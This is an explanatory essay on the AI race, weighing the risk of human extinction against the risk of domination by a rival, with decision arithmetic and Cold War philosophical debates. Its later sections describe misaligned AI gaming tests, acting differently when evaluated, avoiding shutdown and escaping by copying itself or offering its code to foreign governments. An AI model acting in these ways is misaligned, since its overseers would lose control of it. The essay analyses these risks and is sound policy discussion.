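# The AI race: the risk that everyone dies against the risk that a rival wins

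## The two fears about an AI race

The AI race is the competition between companies, and between the governments that back them, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Two fears dominate the debate about where it leads. Some researchers and politicians think that competitors in a hurry will build a machine that nobody can control and that could kill everyone, including the winners. Others worry mainly about losing. They expect the winner to gain power over every other country, and they would rather accept the risks of building the machine than live under a rival that built it first. People who fear extinction tend to want to slow or stop the race, while people who fear a rival want to win it, and a government can hardly do both at once.

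The United States and China are the most important states in the AI race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they doubt that China is racing in the same sense. Companies do most of the work. By early 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how the race might go. Meta competes with them in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the main developers in China.

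AI progress in late 2026 is very fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, and found that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) put progress inside that company at about twice its historical rate and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an evaluation organisation, found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that during 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

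### What the terms mean

The dispute is about superintelligence, a technology that does not exist yet. It would be AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap could be as wide as the one between people and fieldmice. Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come first. AGI would do most cognitive work, including AI research, at least as well as the most competent humans, so superintelligence might follow soon after. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A lead of a few months, which would matter little in most industries, might therefore matter a great deal in AI.

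Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train today's systems partly by rewarding behaviour they like, but many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, so that behaviour does not show which goal a system has. A misaligned superintelligence could kill people without hating them. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose hill stands where an engineer wants to build a reservoir.

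Loss of control is the point at which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes to it. Companies and armies might hand one decision after another to AI until nobody can take them back. A single person might deliberately release a dangerous system. Or automated AI research might advance faster than the safeguards on it, which is the accident people usually have in mind when they talk about a race.

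Omnicide is the killing of all or almost all humans, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition follows *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which sorts omnicides into five categories by who, if anyone, intended the killing. One category covers unintended killing, and the other four cover intentional killing by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, and by AI itself. The paper excludes extinction through falling birth rates because nobody is killed.

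In their scenarios, loss of control and omnicide are separate events. In the story about killing by AI, the survivors of a war live comfortably under the rule of AI systems, which turn them into raw material only after building an economy that no longer needs people. Humanity could therefore lose control and live on, powerless, for some time or even permanently. Omnicide can also happen while every machine obeys its orders. In the story about states, governments program their "red lines" into fleets of drones. One border violation triggers an automatic response that crosses another line, and the exchange grows into a world war that almost nobody survives. Rivalry between states is therefore a reason to fear omnicide even if alignment turns out to be easy.

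Domination means that one state, or the people who run it, holds power that no other state can resist. To dominate through AI, a state would need a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or disarm every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from a lesser superiority, in which a state could coerce others with cyberweapons or better drones but would still be deterred by their nuclear arsenals. The fear of losing is strongest only when a rival could gain a decisive advantage, because a country that can still threaten nuclear retaliation has not lost its independence.

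### How a race could end

The table lists the main endings in these terms. "Safe" here means only that the superintelligence does what the people in charge of it want, whether or not those people are kind.

| Ending | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe win | One's own side builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it. |
| Safe loss | A rival builds it first and keeps control of it. |
| Loss of control | Somebody builds it, and no human controls it. |
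| War | A state attacks a rival's AI programme, or the rivalry turns violent in some other way, before anyone finishes. |
| Agreed stop | The racers halt together before anyone finishes. |

If one country wins the AI race safely, its rival loses, and so do most other countries, which could not have won. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), which considers what happens if states do not coordinate, uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for a middle-sized country's strategy of allying itself with a superpower and hoping for the best. For this to work, the superpower has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. Even then, the ally has no recourse against anything the superpower decides to do.

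Even a safe win would not necessarily be good for the citizens of the winning state. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat war and loss of control as the first barriers to victory, and the concentration of power at home as a further one. A system strong enough to overpower foreign armies would also give the few people who control it unprecedented power over their own country. They argue that a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to defend.

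War is on the list because a state that expects to lose the race may attack before it does. If a government believes that its rival is a year away from a decisive advantage, that year may be its last chance to act. Hendrycks and colleagues think that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation, and that the worst outcome they can foresee is the death of everyone. It is also possible that none of the five endings happens, because AI progress stalls well short of superintelligence or several states reach it at about the same time and keep one another in check.

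People who fear omnicide consider loss of control the worst ending, whoever causes it. They see a safe loss as bad, but people would survive it and the situation might still change. Their preferred ending is the agreed stop. People who fear losing rank the safe loss at or near the bottom, so many of them distrust the agreed stop, because if one side secretly breaks the agreement, the side that kept it ends up with a safe loss. Both camps want to avoid war, but they disagree about whether racing or restraint makes it more likely.

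### Where "risk omnicide or lose" comes from

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) compare the reasoning in an AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat by the communists would be worse than risking nuclear war. They write that officials might similarly tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seems unacceptable. If the choice is "risk omnicide or lose", some might take the gamble.

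They mean this as a warning. They think fully automating AI research at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lead to a loss of control, so an official who accepted a ten per cent risk might be accepting a much larger one. The danger also grows with the number of powers taking the risk, which they compare to a global game of Russian roulette. If each power ran an independent ten per cent risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19 per cent with two powers and 41 per cent with five.

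For contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its scientists feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked his colleague Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Calculations put the real risk below that, and the test went ahead. A ten per cent risk of losing control would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is imperfect because physicists could calculate what a bomb would do to the air, and nobody can yet calculate what a superintelligence would do. But it shows how much more risk a government might accept if it feared a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues want to remove the temptation to take such risks by having states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for a decisive advantage, a deterrent they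 call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

*How to make the best of the most important century?* (Karnofsky, 2021), a post on the blog Cold Takes, described two "frames" for thinking about AI that could automate science. In the "caution" frame, many of the worst outcomes come from building such AI too fast or too carelessly, so the priority is coordination and time. In the "competition" frame, the main concern is which governments and companies benefit first. The two frames can recommend opposite actions. Someone who wants a trustworthy country to lead may support faster AI development there, which looks harmful to someone worried about haste.

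Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took both fears seriously but worried that people would give too much weight to the fear that a rival wins. He argued that helping the good side beat the bad side is more inspiring than preventing an accident that would hurt everybody, and that people tend to be too sure who the good side is. Speeding up a favoured company can also be lucrative and exciting, while misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. These are reasons to expect a bias, but Karnofsky did not claim that they show the fear of a rival is wrong, and they do not.

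He thinks the answer should depend largely on how hard it is to align AI. If alignment is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it as they wish, so it matters who that is. If alignment is very hard, a rushed project ends badly whoever runs it. An informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk gave him little guidance, since some put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5 per cent, others put it above 95 per cent, and the rest were spread out in between.

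### The two arguments in steps

Writers on each side stress different points, and few of them defend every step. Put in order, the argument from the fear of omnicide runs like this:

1. A superintelligence outside human control could kill all or almost all humans, and nobody could undo the mistake.
2. It would endanger everyone regardless of who built it, so the winner of the race would gain nothing by winning.
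3. With present methods, anyone who built a superintelligence would run a substantial risk of losing control of it.
4. Racing raises that risk, because it leaves less time for safety work and gives an advantage to whoever skips it.
5. Omnicide is so much worse than domination that avoiding it should come first.
6. Rivals would hold back if they could verify that others were holding back.

Therefore the racers should slow down or stop together.

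The argument from the fear of losing has a well-known statement in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Its general form is this:

1. The first state to build superintelligence and keep control of it would gain a decisive advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals.
2. A hostile rival could get there first, and is trying to or soon will.
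3. That rival would use its advantage to dominate other states, perhaps permanently.
4. No agreement to stop would hold, because the reward for breaking it is too great.
5. The risk of losing control is low enough to accept, or a comfortable lead would give the leader time to make it so.

Therefore one's own state should get there first, and by as wide a margin as it can.

Both arguments assume that superintelligence would be powerful enough to overwhelm a great power. Katzke and Futerman use this assumption against the case for racing. They argue that anyone who believes a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed state must also believe it could destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument alone does not refute someone who thinks control will be easy.

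A person can also take the risk that everyone dies seriously and still want to race. Aschenbrenner expects extreme safety problems and thinks that a country two years ahead would have time to stop and work on them, while a country two months ahead would not. Karnofsky had already noted in 2021 that a cautious person might favour haste now so that one country gains a clear enough lead to take its time later. That plan works only if hurrying produces a long lead and the leader then slows down. If rivals speed up in response, hurrying leaves less time for safety work instead of more.

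## How to weigh extinction against domination

Most people would rather live under a foreign power than see everyone die. That preference alone does not settle whether a country should race, because every policy a government could choose carries some chance of extinction and some chance of domination. Racing might raise the chance of extinction and lower the chance of domination. Whether racing is worth it depends on the size of those two changes and on how much worse extinction is than domination.

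### The choice as an inequality

Suppose a country can either race to build superintelligence or hold back. Count domination by a rival as a loss of 1, and extinction, the most complete form of omnicide, as a loss of k. If k is 10, a 1 per cent chance of extinction is as bad as a 10 per cent chance of domination. A safe win counts as no loss, and so does a future in which nobody builds superintelligence. Three probabilities complete the description:

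- r is the chance that the country's own project kills everyone.
- q is the chance that the rival builds superintelligence if the country holds back.
- t is the chance that the rival's superintelligence, once built, kills everyone.

Assume for now that racing guarantees finishing first. The only bad result of racing is then that the country's own project kills everyone, so the expected loss is r·k. If the country holds back, nothing bad happens unless the rival builds superintelligence, which has probability q. In that event the rival's project either kills everyone (probability t, loss k) or stays under control and brings domination (probability 1 − t, loss 1). Racing is better when

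r·k < q(t·k + 1 − t)

As long as r is larger than q·t, this is the same as

k < q(1 − t) / (r − q·t)

The top of the fraction is how much holding back raises the chance of domination, and the bottom is how much it lowers the chance of extinction. If holding back adds 30 percentage points of domination risk and removes 10 points of extinction risk, a country should race only if it thinks extinction is less than three times as bad as domination. If r is no larger than q·t, holding back does not lower the chance of extinction, so racing is better for every k.

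### Three cases

Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence. The American government believes that building it carries a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival, and that China will build it with 20 per cent probability if the United States does not. It regards loss of control and a Chinese decisive advantage as equally bad, so k is 1. Racing then has an expected loss of 0.1 and holding back an expected loss of 0.2, so the government races.

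The example needs no figure for the extinction risk from China's project because, when k is 1, the two disasters count as equally bad. For any other k, that figure matters. If China's project would also carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction, holding back lowers the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 2 per cent and raises the chance of domination from zero to 18 per cent. Racing is then better only if k is below 18/8, or 2.25, so a government that thought extinction three times as bad as Chinese domination should hold back.

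In this model, a more careless rival strengthens the case for racing, so the limit rises with China's risk of losing control. It would fall to 2 if China ran no such risk and rise to 3.5 if the risk were 30 per cent. At 50 per cent there would be no limit, because the chance of extinction would be 10 per cent whether America held back or ran its own project.

If the rival is certain to build superintelligence and its project is exactly as dangerous as one's own, then q is 1 and t equals r. Both sides of the inequality then contain r·k, which cancels and leaves 0 < 1 − r, so racing is better however large k is. This is the arithmetic behind the argument that somebody else will build it anyway. It is correct, but it depends on the rival being certain to build. With both risks at 10 per cent, racing is better only if k is below 9 when the rival is 50 per cent likely to build, below 81 when it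 is 90 per cent likely, and below 891 when it is 99 per cent likely. At those risks, someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than domination should hold back even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that the rival will not build.

The guarantee of finishing first is the least realistic assumption so far. Suppose instead that racing wins only half the time, and that the hurry on both sides raises the total risk of extinction to 20 per cent. Racing then brings a 40 per cent chance of a safe win and a 40 per cent chance of domination. If the country holds back, a rival that builds can do so without hurry, and its risk of causing extinction stays at 10 per cent. When the rival is only 20 per cent likely to build, racing is worse on both counts, whatever the value of k. When the rival is certain to build, racing is better only if k is below 5. Under these assumptions, even a government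 that set k at 1 should race only if it thought the rival more than 60 per cent likely to build.

| Case | Extinction and domination if the country races | Extinction and domination if it holds back | Racing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing guarantees victory, rival 20% likely to build | 10% and 0% | 2% and 18% | if k is below 2.25 |
| Racing guarantees victory, rival certain to build at equal risk | 10% and 0% | 10% and 90% | always |
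| Racing wins half the time, rival 20% likely to build | 20% and 40% | 2% and 18% | never |
| Racing wins half the time, rival certain to build | 20% and 40% | 10% and 90% | if k is below 5 |

None of these percentages is a forecast. Experts' estimates of the extinction risk differ enormously, and q is not fixed, since a rival may race only because it expects the other side to. The table is mainly useful for finding where people disagree. For example, two people can agree about how bad extinction is and still disagree about racing, because only one of them thinks the rival will build superintelligence whatever happens.

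The inequality also leaves out things a government should consider. It omits war, and it treats a safe win as harmless, although Katzke and Futerman, like Rendall and colleagues, warn that winning could endanger the winner's own democracy. Suppose a safe win carried a 10 per cent chance of a domestic tyranny as bad as foreign domination. With Katzke and Futerman's figures and equal risks, the limit on k would fall from 2.25 to about 1.1, and a 20 per cent chance would remove the case for racing. The inequality also ignores the possible benefits of a safe superintelligence, which would favour racing if holding back meant losing them for good.

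### Russell and Hook on "better dead than red"

We cannot calculate k. Using the example of climate change, Broome (2013) argues in *A small chance of disaster* that a small chance of a great disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision, but that knowing whether it is requires a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be. Philosophers debated the same kind of judgement during the Cold War when they asked whether it would be better to be "red" or dead.

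The best-known quarrel took place in 1958 in an American magazine, the *New Leader*, between the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who campaigned for nuclear disarmament, and the American philosopher Sidney Hook. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 84936* (2004), a catalogue entry, lists a July exchange in which Hook answered Russell's "Freedom to Survive" with "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

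In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalls that Hook thought Russian rule over the world so dreadful that "it would be better the human race should cease to exist". That would make k less than 1. Russell replied that nobody knows the future, and that it might be immensely better than the past as long as people survive. His example was that Genghis Khan was horrible but Kublai Khan, who ruled only a generation later, was admirable. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of counterexamples, so he fell back on the claim that any chance of a better world depends on hope. He conceded that this was "not a logical argument", though he expected most people to find it convincing.

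Hook's position was more complicated than Russell's summary of it. In *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a magazine symposium, Hook called it "patently absurd" to think that nuclear war and surrender were the only alternatives. The balance of terror had prevented both so far, and he thought it could continue until the powers agreed on disarmament with proper controls. He warned that if the West disarmed alone, it might end up "both Red and Dead". He also thought it dogmatic to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life. Much of his case rested on his belief that a strong and intelligent policy carried little risk of extinction, so he could recommend it without deciding exactly how bad extinction would be.

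But Hook also denied that survival comes before everything else. Some of his opponents held that words like "right" and "wrong" lose their meaning if nobody will be left alive. He answered that the same reasoning would permit any brutality in the rush for the lifeboats once everyone aboard seems doomed. He also argued that if the fear of a nuclear holocaust justifies giving in to a tyrant, the people who died fighting fascism could ask why anyone had expected them to fight evils that the living find tolerable.

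McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, answers this kind of argument by pointing out that a soldier who risks death for a country usually assumes that other people will survive to benefit. Even if each person is willing to risk one life, it does not follow that everyone should be willing to risk all lives together. Hook had anticipated this objection. He doubted that a nuclear war would leave no survivors, and he asked why the resistance fighters should have fought if they had known that the survivors would later surrender to another despot. That is a fair question about loyalty to the dead, but it does not show that extinction is no worse than defeat.

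Russell came to want to avoid war with the Soviet Union almost whatever the consequences, but Hook pointed out that he had once urged the West to use its atomic monopoly as a threat. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds it reasonably clear that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war soon after 1945. He may have changed his position without coming to think better of Soviet rule. While only America had atomic bombs, a war would have been terrible but would hardly have ended humanity. Once both sides had large arsenals, the same threat carried a much greater risk of extinction, so a person could reasonably have changed position even if their k stayed the same.

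### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

The philosopher Gregory Kavka tried to make this choice without k. His Disaster Avoidance Principle, which McMahan quotes and criticises, applies when a person has no reliable figures for how bad or how likely two disasters are, but can say with confidence which is worse and which is more likely. Kavka thought it was then rational to pick the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". He preferred nuclear deterrence to disarmament because he believed that deterrence was less likely to lead to nuclear war, the worse disaster, than disarmament was to lead to Soviet domination.

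Kavka's rule adds together the chances of the two disasters, regardless of which is worse, so in an AI race it always gives the same answer as setting k at 1. On Katzke and Futerman's figures, disaster has a 10 per cent chance if America races and a 20 per cent chance if it does not, so the rule favours racing. Kavka argued that without numbers nobody can say how much extra risk of the lesser disaster is worth accepting to avoid the greater one, so he did not have to believe that the two were equally bad. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, similarly suggests that the rational response to a catastrophic risk may depend on whether people have numerical probabilities, only comparisons, or neither.

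McMahan objected that applying Kavka's rule takes more information than it seems to, because either policy could lead to either disaster. America might fall under Soviet domination despite its deterrent, and a disarmed America might still suffer a nuclear war. If domination despite the deterrent was more likely than war despite disarmament, nobody could tell without numbers which policy had the better chance of avoiding both disasters. An AI race also requires numbers, since a country that races can still lose, and the people of a country that holds back can still die from its rival's mistake. For example, if racing wins only half the time and the rival is certain to build, the total chance of disaster is 60 per cent for racing and 100 per cent for holding back.

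McMahan proposed a different rule. A policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. This holds only if the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and other harms do not outweigh the benefit. He used this rule to argue that even giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally would be better than deterrence as America then practised it, though he thought a much smaller arsenal might be better still. His rule does not settle Katzke and Futerman's example, because holding back would raise the chance of domination more than twice as much as it lowered the chance of extinction. A government would therefore still need some view of k to decide.

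### Compton and the burning atmosphere

The physicist Arthur Compton is the standard example of someone who gave extinction an enormous weight. Katzke and Futerman quote him as supposedly saying, about the possibility that the first atomic test would vaporise the atmosphere, that it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to him a limit of three in a million on that risk. Together, the remark and the limit imply a very large k, because someone who refused any greater risk of extinction, even to escape certain domination, would have to think extinction more than 300,000 times as bad as domination.

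The evidence for the story is weak. Katzke and Futerman take the remark from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in March 1959, almost fourteen years after the test. Hendrycks and colleagues cite no source for the threshold, and they set the conversation after the defeat of Germany. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the remark about Nazi slavery makes sense only while Germany could still win. If Compton set his limit after Germany had lost, he no longer had to weigh the risk to the atmosphere against the risk of a Nazi victory, and we could infer little from his limit about the risk he would have accepted with a rival close behind.

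Even a wartime refusal would have made sense only if Germany might fail to build a bomb or might also hold back. Whether a bomb could ignite the air depended on physics, which was the same for a German bomb. If Germany had been certain to explode one, American restraint would not have protected the atmosphere, and k would have cancelled out, as it does when a rival is sure to build superintelligence at equal risk. The analogy with AI is imperfect here, because the danger of a superintelligence probably depends a good deal on how carefully its builders work, so two projects could carry quite different risks.

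### What makes k small or large

A government may set k close to 1 because it cares most about its own survival. Katzke and Futerman take this assumption from realism, a theory of international relations in which states act primarily to preserve themselves. For such a state, being at the complete mercy of an adversary is already the worst case. They quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that realist states should take threats to humanity just as seriously, since no nation can survive if humanity does not. He saw states' failure to do so as a problem for the theory. Katzke and Futerman accept his premise but not his conclusion, because a state may think that removing a threat to humanity would expose it to a likelier threat to its own survival, as America does in their example.

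Sears's argument shows that extinction is at least as bad for a state as conquest, so k should not be below 1. It does not show that k should be any higher, because a state that counts its own subjugation as a total loss has nothing further to lose if everybody dies. Katzke and Futerman agree that for humanity as a whole, human survival matters more than American national security. Their case for cooperation does not rely on this, because they think both governments would prefer that nobody built superintelligence even if each cared only about itself.

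The citizens of a conquered state keep their lives, but suppose domination takes away half of what makes those lives worth living. Death is then twice as bad for them as domination, so k is 2. If domination takes away a tenth, k is 10. Only someone who expected life under the rival to be worse than no life should put k below 1. McMahan thought that most people in the West would find life under Soviet domination worth living, since most people who already lived under it did. He also argued that those who would rather die than submit have no good claim to decide for everyone, because they could still choose death under Soviet rule, while a nuclear war would give no choice to people who wanted to live.

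Taking other countries into account raises k. Extinction kills everyone, including the citizens of the winning state and of countries that took no part in the race, while domination does the most harm to people who were free before. McMahan suspected that for much of the world, life under Soviet domination might be no worse than life already was. He asked whether it was worse to be a dissident in communist Poland than to have been one in Iran under the Shah. But he was extrapolating from the Soviet bloc of the 1980s, and a regime with a superintelligence could be much more oppressive.

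How long domination lasts probably matters most. If humanity would otherwise flourish for another 10,000 years, and domination halves the value of life while it lasts, then a century of domination loses the equivalent of 50 good years. Extinction would lose all 10,000, so k is 200. If domination never ends, half the value of the future is lost and k is only 2. On Katzke and Futerman's figures with equal risks, a k of 200 is a reason to hold back and a k of 2 is a reason to race. Even a one in ten chance that domination never ends lowers k from 200 to about 18, and an even chance lowers it to about 4.

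Those who thought extinction far worse than Soviet rule usually expected humanity to recover from tyranny. Russell's example of the two Khans depends on that expectation, and McMahan wrote that Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever". Five years later the Soviet Union dissolved. That is some evidence that tyrannies do not last, but the Soviet Union always had powerful foreign rivals, which a state that dominated the whole world would not have.

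Hook gave an early argument for the opposite view. When people resisted Hitler, some countries were still free or still hostile to him. A communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order any community to hand over its resistance fighters or face immediate destruction, and the desire to survive that had led people to disarm would lead them to obey. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI-driven surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call the fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable because a superintelligence could greatly increase a government's power to coerce and manipulate people. If they are right, history is a poor guide, because past tyrannies depended on soldiers and officials who could change sides. But the same worry applies to whoever wins the race, so it supports racing only if one's own side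 is much less likely than its rival to become a tyranny.

A very large k also requires counting people who would never be born as part of the loss. Many people doubt that they count, because someone who never exists cannot be worse off. On that view, extinction harms only those who die in it, while a lasting tyranny harms generation after generation of people who do exist. McMahan replied with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so eventually no one alive would have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, they could not complain that domination had made them worse off. The reason for sparing future people from tyranny must therefore be impersonal, meaning that it does not depend on anyone being made worse off. From an impersonal point of view, it seems more important that worthwhile lives continue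 at all than that they be free from tyranny.

He added some more positive reasons. People depend on later generations to finish their projects and carry on their culture, so their own lives would lose much of their meaning if they expected to be the last. The growth of a culture may also be valuable in itself. And if bringing a miserable person into existence is wrong because it harms that person, then bringing a happy person into existence must benefit that person, and we have at least some moral reason to do it.

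This last reason leads to a problem that philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. If every additional worthwhile life makes the world better, a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. McMahan suggested avoiding this by giving the quality of life more weight than the number of lives, but that makes a high k harder to defend. If a fall in quality is worse than an equal fall in numbers, a permanent tyranny that halves the quality of life destroys more than half of the future's value, and k falls below 2. It stays above 1 as long as life under the tyranny is still worth living.

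## Why every side would lose if a superintelligence escaped control

Comparing racing with holding back requires estimating the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone. People who fear this outcome argue that the chance is substantial no matter who builds the system. They base their argument on how developers train AI, and conclude that winning the race would not protect the winner.

### From training to shared catastrophe

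Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour rather than writing in goals line by line, and the rewarded behaviour does not show which goal a system has. Suppose a company rewards a coding system whenever its programs pass a set of tests. The system might end up aiming to write good programs or aiming to pass tests. Both aims lead to the same behaviour as long as writing a good program is the easiest way to pass, but they lead to different behaviour once the system can alter the tests. Rendall and colleagues note that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn their rewards, and that some already knowingly break rules to do so. The most advanced systems can also often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

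A system with an unintended goal could still be harmless, so the argument also relies on the claims that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and that a system can rarely reach its goal after someone has switched it off. If they are right, a misaligned superintelligence would have reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown even if nobody had trained it to want either. This applies most clearly to systems that plan far ahead to pursue open-ended goals. A system whose only goal was to finish one report by Friday would gain little from seizing power. But companies increasingly want AI that can run long projects without supervision, and Rendall and colleagues expect states to want AI that increases their power.

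Pulling the plug, as people often suggest, might not work, because a superintelligence could first copy itself across the internet or persuade its operators to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that it might send its own code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise them world domination. The race would then help the system escape, because a government that was losing would be the most tempted to accept.

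A superintelligence that could defeat any army while fighting for a government might be unable to defeat that government, because turning on it would mean losing at least some of its soldiers, factories and legal authority. This is a gap in Katzke and Futerman's argument that a system able to defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it. The system would have less to lose as armies and factories became automated, and a state that wanted a decisive advantage would have good reason to automate both.

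Unlike an atomic bomb, an escaped superintelligence could choose its own targets and resist the engineers trying to dismantle it. If a thief stole a bomb, threats and negotiation might still work, because a human being with something to lose would control it. Copies of an escaped superintelligence could run in many countries at once, and it would have no capital city to threaten. An engineered virus is a closer comparison because it would infect the country that made it as readily as the enemy. But a virus does not plan, and its makers could vaccinate their own population in advance. The winner of an AI race would have no such protection, and it might well be attacked first because its officials would be best placed to switch the system off.

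### Certain death, or too high a chance of it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, defend the strong version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They do not claim that safe superintelligence is impossible in principle.

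Their confidence comes partly from a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who invented contraception. They expect training to produce preferences that are just as hard to predict, and they think very few of these would allow humans to survive. They also think engineers would get only one real attempt. A safety method might work on every system too weak to take over and then fail on the first one strong enough, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

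If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a rival could not use a superintelligence to dominate others, because the rival could not control it either. In the inequality, r and t would both be 1, and racing would not be better for any value of k, even if the rival were certain to build one.

The weaker version is that control might hold, but the chance of failure is too high to accept. Rendall and colleagues take this view and say that catastrophe is not inevitable. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith showed how to estimate such a chance. He split the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

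| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
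| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10 per cent. The probabilities are personal judgements, but the table shows how much the total depends on the difficulty of alignment. Raising the third figure to 80 per cent and keeping the others would give a total of about 10 per cent. A person would have to be almost sure of nearly every step to share the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

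### What researchers and lab staff expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. According to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The average was higher, between 15 and 20 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. About two-thirds of respondents nevertheless thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

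These figures are rough. The questions combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so we cannot tell from the answers how many respondents expected extinction. The median was 5 per cent for disasters caused by AI in general, but 10 per cent for disasters caused by human inability to control AI. Since the second kind of disaster is part of the first, it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, but the gap suggests that many had no settled estimate. The survey is also old for such a fast-moving field. Its participants gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many experts now expect that within a decade.

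Some people inside the leading companies hold similar views. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

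Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. It also mentions the suspicion that such warnings help to make AI products seem all-powerful. Hubinger's reply fits that suspicion poorly, since admitting that a company has no plan for its most dangerous product is bad advertising.

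Hubinger's figure is still a personal estimate, and there are no past superintelligences to check it against. It also covers every outcome over ten years, including the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence. If Hubinger thinks that possibility is real, the implied risk from building one is higher than the figure.

### The attack on a real software project

A test in July 2026 provides more direct evidence about how AI systems pursue their goals. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report*, published that August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In each run, an AI agent inside a simulated network had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters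 that normally block dangerous requests.

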